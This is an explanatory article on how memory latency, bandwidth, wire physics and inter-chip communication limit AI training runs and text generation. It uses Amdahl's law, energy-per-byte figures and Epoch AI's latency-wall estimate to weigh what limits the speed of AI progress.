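# Hardware latency and chip architecture as limits on the speed of AI progress

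## What kinds of delay limit an AI system?

Modern AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and running it often takes several at once. These chips spend only part of their time on arithmetic. They also fetch numbers from memory, send results to one another, and sit idle until something they need arrives.

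Computer engineers have worked on hardware delays since the 1940s. More recently, these delays have become part of a debate about the future of AI. Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the work of improving AI and progress accelerates rapidly. Whether machines can move data fast enough for that depends on which delay is considered and what it slows down.

### Latency and bandwidth

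Latency is the time it takes to complete an operation or deliver a message, however small the message. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second once a transfer has started.

A van carrying 1,000 hard disks of 20 terabytes each on a five-hour drive moves an average of more than a terabyte per second, far more than any home internet connection. But it is useless for a conversation, because even a one-word reply takes five hours. A telephone call carries only a few kilobytes of sound per second, with a delay of a fraction of a second. Sending a second van doubles the bandwidth but does not change the latency.

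Chips show the same split. In the tests for *NCCLbpf* (2026), eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs in one server exchanged messages of different sizes. Anything from 8 bytes to 256 kilobytes took about 32 microseconds (millionths of a second). An exchange of 128 megabytes, 512 times the largest of those small messages, took about 394 microseconds, only twelve times as long. A simple formula captures the pattern:

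time = α + S / β

Here α is the latency, S the message size and β the bandwidth. Fitting the formula to the two timings gives an α of 32 microseconds and an effective β of about 370 gigabytes per second. On that system, latency makes up more than half the total time for any message smaller than about 12 megabytes. Doubling the bandwidth would do little to speed up those messages.

### The processor and its memory

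Most computers still follow a plan that the mathematician John von Neumann set down in 1945, in a draft report on a planned machine called EDVAC. One memory holds both the program and the data. A separate processor fetches an instruction, fetches the numbers it needs, computes, and writes the result back. (The name gives von Neumann more than his share. The engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had written about storing programs in memory before he joined their discussions in 1944.)

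John Backus of IBM, the originator of the programming language Fortran, named the weak point of the von Neumann design in his 1977 Turing Award lecture, published in 1978 as *Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?*. He described the computer as a processor, a store, and a tube between them that carries a single word of data at a time. "I propose to call this tube the von Neumann bottleneck," he said in the passage reproduced in Wordyard's *backus liberated* (2007). His main target was programming languages, which he thought had inherited their word-at-a-time approach from the machine. But in *Function-level computing* (1982), Backus also criticized the hardware directly, because the whole contents of the store must pass through that connection and back, which blocks parallel operation.

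Accelerators have much more memory bandwidth than conventional processors. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, reads up to 3.35 terabytes per second from its main memory, or well over a thousand bytes per clock cycle. But its memory and computation are still separate. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year roadmap from university and industry researchers, describes today's computers as keeping computation and storage apart and spending more energy on moving data than on computing with it.

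### From registers to other buildings

Chip designers ease the bottleneck with a hierarchy of memories, placing small ones next to the arithmetic units and larger ones further away. The nearest are registers, which hold the numbers in immediate use. The next nearest is SRAM, fast memory on the processor chip itself, which usually forms two levels of cache called L1 and L2. SRAM holds little data and takes up a lot of chip area. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits beside the processor and holds most models' weights today. Data not held in these memories has to come from other chips, other servers or other buildings.

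Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran timed the levels inside an H100 in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025). For the caches and HBM, they used a chain of reads in which each read supplies the address of the next, so no two can overlap. The nanosecond figures below convert their results from clock cycles at an assumed 1.75 billion cycles per second. The figure for other servers comes from *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) and is for small messages between two H100s through network cards. The figure for other buildings is calculated from the speed of light in glass fibre.

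| Where the data is | Rough size | Rough time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 256 KB in each of the chip's 114 core blocks | 4 cycles, or 2 nanoseconds, per dependent operation |
| L1 cache (SRAM) | 256 KB in each core block | 30–40 cycles, or 20 nanoseconds |
| L2 cache (SRAM) | 50 MB for the whole chip | 273 cycles, or 160 nanoseconds |
| HBM | 80 GB | 659 cycles, or 380 nanoseconds |
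| Other accelerators in the same server or rack | 13–14 TB in a rack of 72 recent GPUs | microseconds to tens of microseconds |
| Accelerators in other servers | petabytes in a large data centre | 16–24 microseconds, there and back |
| Another building 100 km away | as much again | 1 millisecond, there and back |

The times for a single rack are loose because software accounts for much of them. The 32 microseconds for eight B300s is the time for a complete exchange among all of them through a standard library, and a signal takes far less time to cross the wire. The 72-GPU rack is NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, on which *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) tests faster software for such exchanges. Links this short and fast form a scale-up network, which closely couples the accelerators in one server or rack.

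Newer chips do not necessarily have lower latency. In *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured latencies of 490 cycles to the nearer half of the HBM on NVIDIA's H200 and 655 to the farther half. On the later B200, the latencies were 552 and 920 cycles. The B200 is made of two joined pieces of silicon, with twice the L2 cache of the H200, and some of its data is farther away.

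Bandwidth also falls with distance. The GB200 pairs a conventional processor with B200 GPUs. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports a measured 3,963 gigabytes per second from a GPU's own HBM and 304 from the memory attached to the conventional processor. That is a thirteenfold difference between two memories that a program can address as one. According to *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), a B200's links to the other GPUs in its server nominally carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, and a network card to other servers carries 50.

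A chip can hide much of its memory latency by requesting data before it needs it. The H100's memory connection carries 3.35 terabytes per second, and each request takes about 380 nanoseconds, so keeping the connection full requires more than a million bytes in transit at any moment. GPUs manage this by running thousands of threads and switching to another whenever one stalls. This works only while there is independent work to switch to, so how much latency a GPU can hide depends largely on which steps of an AI model's computation have to wait for earlier ones.

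### Training a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks mainly multiply their inputs by large tables of numbers, called the model's weights. Training is the process of finding good values for these weights.

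Training proceeds in gradient steps. The system runs a batch of text forward through the model's layers and compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one. It then works backward from the last layer to the first to calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. Finally, it adjusts all the weights and takes the next batch. This takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per weight per token, a rule that *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) uses to estimate the size of training runs.

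Much of this can happen at the same time. The texts in a batch do not depend on each other. Even the positions within one text can go through a layer together, because the whole text already exists. The waiting occurs elsewhere:

- each layer needs the output of the layer below it;
- the backward pass needs the result of the forward pass;
- each gradient step needs the weights that the previous step produced.

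A run of a million steps in 90 days therefore leaves less than eight seconds for each step, whatever the number of chips.

The chips also have to agree on the result. In the simplest arrangement every chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the batch, so that each ends up with a different gradient. They combine these in an all-reduce, a communication step in which many chips sum their partial results and each receives the total. One common method passes pieces of the data around a ring. For N chips and M bytes, Janapa Reddi gives the time as

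T = 2 · (N − 1)/N · M/B + 2 · (N − 1) · α

where B is the bandwidth of a link and α the latency of one hop. The part that depends on bandwidth hardly changes as the ring grows, since (N − 1)/N approaches one. The latency part keeps growing: 14 hops for 8 chips, 1,998 for 1,000. Other methods avoid this. In recursive doubling, chips exchange results in pairs, then the pairs exchange with other pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 chips. The simulator in *KernelSight-LM* (2026) uses a start-up term that grows only weakly with the number of chips, and its formula fits measured times closely. So the cost of latency in a large cluster depends partly on the algorithm, and the hardware alone does not fix it.

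### Generating text

A trained model first processes the user's prompt in parallel, as in training, because all the tokens are already available. It then generates its output one token at a time, a phase called decoding. Each new token depends on the tokens before it and has to pass through every layer in order, so a 1,000-token answer from an 80-layer model requires 80,000 layer computations in sequence. Some systems guess a few tokens ahead and check the guesses together, which reduces the number of sequential steps but doesn't eliminate them.

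Large models add another delay when they have to be split across chips. The 70 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. Engineers often split every layer across several chips, which then have to merge their partial results twice per layer, after the attention block and after the feed-forward block. With 80 layers, that makes 160 of these merges, called all-reduces, for every token.

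These messages are small. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) gives their size as 128 kilobytes for a 70-billion-weight model that serves eight requests at once. At the bandwidth estimated above for the B300s, moving that much data takes about a third of a microsecond, while the latency is 32 microseconds. If all 160 exchanges had that latency, they would add about 5 milliseconds to every token, and almost all of that would be latency.

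The measured share of decoding time spent on communication between GPUs varies a good deal with the model, the number of chips and the software. In a workload from *flash-comm* (2026), all-reduce takes 1.68 milliseconds of a 14.73-millisecond decoding step, or 11.4%. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the share can reach 30–40%.

### Amdahl's law

How much would it help to remove such a delay? The computer architect Gene Amdahl supplied the standard way of working this out in 1967. If a fraction p of a job's time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

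overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A delay that seems minor on today's chips can become the main limit on faster ones. In the decoding step of 14.73 milliseconds, the all-reduce takes 11% of the time. Eliminating it would cut the step to 13.05 milliseconds, a 13% gain in speed. If everything except the all-reduce became ten times faster, the step would take 2.99 milliseconds, a speedup of only 4.9 times, and the all-reduce would account for 56% of the time. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and memory, the speedup could not exceed 8.8 times. If communication had started at 35% of the step, the limit would be 2.9 times.

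The law applies to a job of fixed size, but training jobs often grow. Engineers with faster chips can use a larger model or a larger batch, so that each step does more arithmetic for the same amount of waiting. A larger batch does not help a user who is waiting for the next token of one answer.

### Three different speeds

"Faster AI" can mean a larger training run, a quicker model or a shorter research cycle. The size of a training run is the number of FLOPs that fit into a few months. It depends on how many chips can work together, how busy they stay, and how many steps must run in sequence. A delay of a few microseconds matters little to a training run as long as each step has enough computation to hide it.

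Thinking speed is the number of tokens per second in a single chain of reasoning. A decoding step of 14.73 milliseconds gives about 68 tokens per second. If the same step served 128 users at once, the system would produce about 8,700 tokens per second, but each user would still receive 68. Adding hardware increases the number of conversations, or copies of an AI researcher, that can run at once well before it makes any one of them faster.

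The third speed is how quickly one round of improvement is completed, from the present model to a better one that can take over the work. A round includes having ideas, running experiments, training and testing, and may include waiting for new chips.

A limit on one of these need not limit the others. Even if training runs longer than a few months were not worthwhile and communication capped the size of shorter ones, finished models could still generate text faster every year. A slow model can do a lot of research if the work can be divided among many copies. If researchers can test a better training method in a day on a few hundred chips, that method shortens the round even if the largest possible run stays the same size.

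The speeds sometimes affect each other. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model on text it has just generated, so slow decoding lengthens that part of training. Amdahl's law again applies: speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part takes. Suppose a round takes 100 days, with 90 for a training run and 10 for the AI's reasoning. A model that reasoned infinitely fast would finish the round in 90 days. If training took 10 days and reasoning took 90, it would finish in 10.

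## Why does moving data cost more than computing with it?

The circuit that multiplies two numbers is tiny, but the numbers may have to travel centimetres through metal wires to reach it, which takes time and energy. Smaller transistors make the multiplication faster and reduce the energy it uses, but they do much less to reduce the time and energy needed to send data through the wires.

### Resistance and capacitance

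To send a 1 along a wire, a transistor pushes electric charge into it until the voltage at the far end is high enough to switch the next transistor. The wire's capacitance determines how much charge this takes, and its resistance slows the flow. Both increase in proportion to length, so the delay increases with the square of the length:

delay ≈ 0.4 · r · c · L²

Here r and c are the wire's resistance and capacitance per millimetre, and L is its length. A copper wire 100 nanometres wide and 100 nanometres high has a resistance of about 2,000 ohms and a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. A signal takes about 160 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to travel 1 millimetre along this wire, but about 16 nanoseconds to travel 10 millimetres.

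Designers keep delay from growing with the square of a wire's length by cutting long wires into segments and putting a repeater, a small amplifier, between them. A signal crosses ten 1-millimetre segments in 1.6 nanoseconds, plus the repeaters' own delay. *Wires: A User's Guide*, a set of slides for chip designers, plots the delay of such wires on a scale from 20 to 180 picoseconds per millimetre. Light in glass takes about 5 picoseconds to travel the same distance.

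A thinner wire carries signals more slowly over the same distance. If its width and height both shrink to 0.7 times their original size, its cross-section halves and its resistance per millimetre doubles, while its capacitance per millimetre stays about the same. The effect on a chip depends on whether the wire also gets shorter. *The Future of Wires* (Ho, Mai and Horowitz, 2001) examined what happens as chip features shrink from 180 to 35 nanometres. Wires between neighbouring circuits get shorter as the circuits shrink, so their delays fall in step with the transistors' switching times or lag slowly behind. A wire across the whole chip stays the same length. With repeaters, its delay remains constant, so it grows relative to the transistors' switching times as these get shorter.

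The advantage of short wires has since diminished, because copper's resistivity rises in very narrow wires. Electrons in copper travel roughly 40 nanometres between collisions, and in a narrower wire they also scatter off its surfaces and the boundaries between copper crystals. Calculations in *Overcoming Quantum Resistivity Scaling in Nanoscale Interconnects Using Delafossite PdCoO2* (2025) show resistivity rising steeply below a width of about 40 nanometres, while *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (Islam, 2026) puts the sharp rise near 25 nanometres. Copper also needs a lining to stop it from leaking into the insulation, and *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026) notes that this lining cannot shrink along with the wire. With 2 nanometres of lining on every side, copper fills 64% of a wire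 20 nanometres across, but only 44% of a 12-nanometre wire.

This problem mostly affects short wires, because long-distance wires run in thicker layers higher up in the chip. Still, according to *Control of Cu morphology on TaN barrier and combined Ru-TaN barrier/liner substrates* (2024), the latest transistor designs lose the benefit of faster switching if the delays in the wires between transistors do not also fall.

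### The energy of distance

Each time a wire goes from 0 to 1, the power supply delivers an energy of C · V², where C is the wire's capacitance and V is the voltage. At 0.8 volts, the wire in the example takes about 0.13 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per millimetre. Random data causes this change on one bit in four, so moving a byte takes about 0.26 picojoules per millimetre. Moving a byte across a chip 29 millimetres wide, about the size of NVIDIA's A100 GPU from 2020, takes about 7 picojoules.

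Resistance doesn't appear in this formula, so a thicker wire can speed up a signal without saving much energy. Repeaters use additional energy because their transistors have their own capacitance. Designers can save about 30% of the energy by accepting a delay 10% above the minimum.

Smaller transistors have less capacitance to charge, but a millimetre of wire has about the same capacitance as before. Only a lower voltage would greatly reduce the energy needed to send a signal along it, and voltages have almost stopped falling. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) compares manufacturing processes from 45 down to 7 nanometres. The energy of an addition fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.3 and that of a multiplication by 2.1 to 3.2, but the energy per length of wire fell by a factor of less than 2. The energy of an SRAM access fell by a factor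 of 1.3 to 2.4. The energy of a main memory access fell more, by a factor of 6.3, because manufacturers moved the memory next to the processor as HBM.

The best-known comparison comes from *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, a 2014 paper by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz. In its figures for 45-nanometre chips, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading from a small cache takes 10 picojoules, from a large cache 100, and from memory chips outside the processor 1,300 to 2,600, which is as much energy as 350 to 700 multiplications. An 8-bit addition takes only 0.03 picojoules, but a conventional processor uses 20 to 40 picojoules just to control each instruction.

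AI chips reduce the overhead of moving data by using each number many times once it arrives. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) describes Google's design, a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. Each fetched number is used in more than 100 operations, so the overhead per operation falls more than tenfold.

*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of AI energy use with newer figures for the A100. All but the last row come from measurements on the chip.

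| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP in a matrix unit | 0.70 pJ |
| One 16-bit FLOP in a general-purpose unit | 13 pJ |
| Reading a byte from SRAM in the same core block | 13 pJ |
| Reading a byte from the L2 cache | 38 pJ |
| Reading a byte from HBM | 105 pJ |
| Sending a byte over a link to another GPU | 64 pJ |

Using these energy figures, the model predicted the measured energy of A100 runs with an average error of 3 to 7%. The figure for the link comes from a 2020 talk and covers only the link itself. Moving a byte from one GPU's HBM to another's takes about 270 picojoules in total.

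Fetching a 16-bit number from HBM therefore takes as much energy as 300 operations in a matrix unit. Most of that energy is used after the data reaches the GPU chip. Karfakis and colleagues attribute 68 of the 105 picojoules per byte to overhead on the chip and 37 to the memory and its connection.

The energy gap between on-chip and off-chip memory is narrower than people often say. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the energy of a DRAM access at about a hundred times that of an on-chip one, much as Horowitz did. On the A100, however, reading a byte from HBM takes 8 times as much energy as reading one from the nearest SRAM, and less than 3 times as much as reading one from the L2 cache. HBM is far closer to the processor than the memory modules of 2014 were, and data from a modern chip's large caches now has to travel a long way too. HBM has improved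 further since the A100. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives rough figures of 40 watts and 1,638 gigabytes per second for one stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation. That is 24 picojoules per byte for the stack, excluding the energy needed to move the data across the processor. A GPU with eight such stacks would still use 320 watts on them at full speed.

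In a language model, the energy gap between moving data and computing with it depends on how many users share each read of the weights. To produce one token, Llama 3 70B has to read all 140 gigabytes of its weights, which takes 14.7 joules at the A100's energy per byte. The arithmetic is two operations per weight, which takes 0.1 joules. For a single user, reading the weights therefore takes about 150 times as much energy as calculating with them. If 128 users share the read, the arithmetic for all of them takes 12.5 joules, nearly as much as the read itself.

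In practice, the arithmetic for one user takes somewhat more energy, because matrix units work on blocks of fixed size and fill the unused part with zeros. In runs with a smaller Llama model and few simultaneous users, the chip did up to 64 times as many operations as it needed. The padding accounted for up to a fifth of the energy used above idle power.

### How many operations per byte?

A chip can move data while it calculates, so only the slower activity determines the running time, but both use energy. This is why some of the A100 runs of Karfakis and colleagues took almost equally long but differed 6.6-fold in energy. Which activity is slower depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations it does for each byte it moves.

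*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much arithmetic a program must do per byte of memory traffic to avoid leaving an H100's arithmetic units idle. With 8-bit numbers, the chip can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates per second (each is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two FLOPs). Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can move 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so the program must do about 299 multiply-accumulates per byte.

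Multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns takes M·K·N multiply-accumulates. With one byte per number, and if the chip reads each input and writes the result only once, it moves MK + KN + MN bytes. The arithmetic intensity is therefore

MKN / (MK + KN + MN) = 1 / (1/M + 1/N + 1/K)

For square matrices of side n this is n/3, so n has to be about 896 to keep an H100 busy. The side is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip does half as many operations per second on them and each number takes twice as many bytes.

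Large models have matrices many thousands of numbers wide, and in training the batch supplies plenty of tokens for the third dimension of the multiplication. In decoding, that dimension is the number of users served at once. With a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights and one user, the chip does about one multiply-accumulate per byte moved and uses 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. With 128 users, it does 124 per byte and uses about 42%. Keeping the arithmetic units fully busy would take around 320 users.

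Spreading the work over more chips makes this harder, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out, because each chip gets a smaller piece. At least one of the three dimensions shrinks, which lowers the intensity on every chip.

### Arithmetic has outgrown memory

Chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth for years. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit performance of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. To keep the 2022 chips busy, a program had to do almost five times as much arithmetic per byte fetched from memory as it did on the 2012 chips.

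Google's TPUs followed a similar trend in the 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses. Between TPU v2 in 2017 and TPU v7 in 2025, peak performance rose 50-fold, from 46 to 2,300 trillion FLOPs per second, while bandwidth rose 12-fold, from 600 to 7,370 gigabytes per second. The balance point therefore rose from 77 to 312 FLOPs per byte, close to the 300 that the survey of AI accelerators uses as its reference line for current data-centre chips.

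Some of the growth in advertised AI performance comes from smaller number formats. This part doesn't widen the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth, because going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the operations per second but also halves the bytes to move for each number.

Geometry explains much of the rest. Arithmetic units fill the area of a chip, while the connections to HBM sit along its edges. Doubling a chip's side length quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge. Smaller transistors make room for more arithmetic units without adding any edge. Memory makers have responded by packing in more connections. HBM4 has 2,048 data pins per stack, twice as many as its predecessor HBM3E, though each pin is slower.

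This has also made bandwidth expensive. According to Ma and Patterson, the price of HBM per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same years, the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by about half on both measures, although all memory prices jumped in 2026. Ma and Patterson expect the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth to keep growing.

### How much of the delay is the speed of light?

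No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres per nanosecond in a vacuum and about 20 in glass fibre. Good copper cables are similar to fibre. At 5 nanoseconds per metre, the minimum travel times look like this, next to the roughly 10 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give for an all-reduce among eight GPUs in one server:

| Distance | One-way travel time | Compared with 10 microseconds |
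|---|---|---|
| Across a chip, 29 mm | 0.15 nanoseconds | 0.0015% |
| Across a rack, 2 m | 10 nanoseconds | 0.1% |
| Across a hall, 100 m | 500 nanoseconds | 5% |
| 1,000 km of fibre | 5 milliseconds | 500 times as long |

An all-reduce usually takes at least two trips, there and back. Between GPUs a metre apart, two trips take 10 nanoseconds, which is a thousandth of the time the all-reduce actually takes.

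Reading the data from HBM takes about 380 nanoseconds on an H100, which is longer than the data spends travelling. The speed of light explains little of this delay, since the memory is only centimetres away. The request has to pass through the caches and the chip's internal network, and the memory chip has to amplify the charge in its cells. Even with a read at the start and a write at the end, an all-reduce in one server could in principle take less than a microsecond.

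The other nine or so go to switching, protocols and software. Just starting a piece of work on a GPU takes microseconds. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed smaller and smaller matrix multiplications on an A100 with NVIDIA's standard library, the time stopped falling at about 4.5 microseconds. The links between TPUs skip the usual layers of network protocol and often use short copper connections. Jouppi describes them as 50 times faster than Ethernet, though that figure doesn't separate latency from bandwidth.

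Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it take 9 microseconds. They think 0.9 microseconds, a tenfold reduction, is about the lowest that anything like present technology could reach, because it is only a few times as long as a single memory access. The speed of light would allow a far shorter delay than that, as long as the chips share a rack.

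Distance adds more delay in a large hall, where a signal takes a microsecond to travel 100 metres and back. That is a small part of today's 16 to 24 microseconds for a round trip between servers, but it would become the largest part if engineers removed most of the software delay. Reducing the delay further would then require moving the chips closer together.

Between cities, the speed of light accounts for most of the delay. A round trip over 1,000 kilometres takes 10 milliseconds, and no switch or protocol can shorten it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as the AI workload that is hardest to move between sites, because its chips have to stay synchronised. This is true of exchanges within each layer of a model, but a training step that lasts several seconds could include one 10-millisecond round trip with hardly any slowdown, if the link also had enough bandwidth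 for the gradients.

### Why larger memories are slower

On a flat chip, four times as many bits take up four times the area, so the farthest bit is twice as far away. The distance grows with the square root of the capacity, whereas in a solid block it would grow with the cube root. Since the delay of a wire with repeaters is proportional to its length, the time to reach a random bit should eventually grow at the same rate as the distance, however good the memory cells are.

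In real memories, latency follows the square root of capacity only loosely. The A100's L2 cache holds about 240 times as much as the SRAM in one core block. The square root of 240 is about 15.5, but latency rises only sevenfold, from 29 clock cycles to 203. HBM on the 80-gigabyte model holds 2,000 times as much as the L2 cache, but its latency of 566 cycles is less than three times as long. Much of a small memory's latency comes from steps that have little to do with distance, such as decoding the address. HBM also packs its bits far more densely than SRAM and stacks them in layers.

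Stacking doesn't give designers the full benefit of the third dimension, because heat has to leave through the surface. If a block doubles in length, width and height, it has eight times the volume to cool but only four times the surface. A stack of HBM4 has at most 16 layers of memory. It is about a centimetre wide and less than a millimetre tall, so it is still much closer to a sheet than a cube.

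## Does communication latency limit how large a training run can be?

A lab can make a training run larger by extending it or by using more chips. Runs rarely last more than six months, because by then the hardware or the training method may be out of date, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Most growth has therefore come from adding chips. In 2017 the first transformer took 8 GPUs and 12 hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16,000 GPUs and two months.

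More chips shorten a run only if they can work at the same time. Training steps must happen in sequence, and each step requires chips to exchange data, which takes some minimum time. This limits how large a run can be completed in a given number of months, however many chips a lab buys. The limit depends mainly on how much text each step can usefully process.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it sends | When |
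|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients for all the weights | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A piece of every weight matrix | Partial results of multiplications | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Each token's intermediate result | When a token moves on to the next group's layers |
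| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Each token's intermediate result | At every layer with experts |

Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, combined the first three. Its developers trained 64 copies of the model at once. They divided each copy's layers into 8 groups and split every layer across its group's 8 GPUs, for a total of 4,096 GPUs.

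Data parallelism needs large but infrequent exchanges. Each GPU that trained Falcon held about 2.8 billion weights. In an all-reduce, a GPU receives roughly two numbers for every weight it holds, or about 11 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A network card that carries 50 gigabytes per second would receive this in 0.2 seconds.

The messages in tensor parallelism are smaller, but chips must wait for them within every layer, as they do in decoding. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a server or rack, where the links are fastest.

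Pipeline parallelism sends little data but can leave chips idle. If the whole batch went through eight groups of layers in one piece, seven groups would always be waiting. Engineers cut the batch into microbatches, so that the first group can start on the next one while the second group works on the last. With P groups and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With 8 groups and 32 microbatches, each group is idle 18% of the time. A schedule from 2024 removes the idle time by postponing the parts of the backward pass that no other group is waiting for. It needs almost twice as many microbatches as groups, so each microbatch contains fewer tokens.

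Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. A layer in these models has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks one or a few experts for each token. The chips send each token's data to the chosen experts and pass on the results.

Large training runs combine data, pipeline and tensor parallelism because the network traffic from each method adds up, while the numbers of chips they can use multiply. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how to spread a model over a large cluster with the least network traffic. They find that with 16 times as many GPUs, a lab should use twice as much data parallelism, twice as much pipeline parallelism and four times as much tensor parallelism.

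### Where utilization starts to fall

Communication already takes up a good part of training time, mostly because of limited bandwidth. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) reproduces estimates from the Belgian research centre IMEC for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. In these estimates, communication takes 20 to 50% of the training time, depending on the generation of GPU, and latency contributes a negligible amount.

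Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to find out how far training can grow before this changes, since an experiment would have taken millions of GPUs. The simulator searches the possible ways of dividing a model across a cluster to find the smallest cluster that can finish training in three months. It assumes that no chip fails and that the model trains on 20 tokens per weight, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. This is often called the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained that way.

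For models without experts, H100s start to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where utilization (the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity in use) falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The threshold for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸. A server of H100s does about three times as much arithmetic as a server of A100s, but its network connection carries only twice as much data.

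Utilization falls because each chip's share of the work gets too small. Doing 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months takes at least 2.6 million H100s running at full 16-bit speed. In the simulator, the batch grows with the size of the run, to about 27 million tokens here, or only ten per GPU. Splitting the layers and matrices across that many GPUs also leaves each one with small pieces, which require more data movement per operation.

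Lower utilization makes large runs more expensive but not impossible. With the methods combined, 16 times as many GPUs might run at half the utilization and still do eight times as much work. Latency isn't the main cause of the lower utilization, because cutting every delay to a tenth raises the simulated threshold only to 10²⁹ FLOP.

### The latency wall

If latency is the limit, adding more GPUs doesn't help. Epoch AI derives the largest possible run as follows. Let N be the number of weights in the model, B the number of tokens in a batch, t_train the time available for the run, and t_latency the minimum time for one matrix multiplication and the data exchange that follows it.

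1. Training uses 20N tokens, so it takes 20N/B steps.
2. The steps run one after another, so each can take at most t_train · B / (20N).
3. Each layer has two multiplications in sequence on the way forward and two on the way back, so a step takes at least 4 · layers · t_latency.

The minimum time for a step can't exceed the time available for it:

4 · layers · t_latency ≤ t_train · B / (20N)

N ≤ t_train · B / (80 · layers · t_latency)

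Epoch AI assumes a three-month training run, batches of 4 million tokens, a model with 120 layers, and a latency of 9 microseconds. This gives a maximum model size of about 360 trillion weights, which it rounds to 400 trillion. The run would consist of 1.8 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each, compared with about six seconds per step for Llama 3.1 405B.

The run takes six FLOPs per weight per token, or 6 · N · 20N = 120N² FLOP in total, which puts the latency wall at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

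Because computation grows with the square of N, the bound on computation is very sensitive to batch size and latency. If the number of layers stays the same, a batch a hundred times larger, at 400 million tokens, raises the bound on N 100-fold and the bound on computation 10,000-fold, to about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. A tenfold cut in latency raises the bound on computation 100-fold.

### How large can a batch be?

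A larger batch reduces the number of training steps only up to a point. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction to change the weights. Doubling a small batch averages out some of the noise, so training needs about half as many steps. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more text to the batch improves it little. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018).

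Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, write the trade-off in a form that is equivalent to these two equations:

tokens needed = D_min · (1 + B/B_crit)

steps needed = S_min · (1 + B_crit/B)

Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens needed to reach a given quality. Doubling the batch again reduces the steps by 25% but takes 50% more tokens, and no batch size can bring the steps below the minimum. A hundredfold larger batch therefore raises the latency limit on the size of a training run 10,000-fold only if the critical batch size grows along with it.

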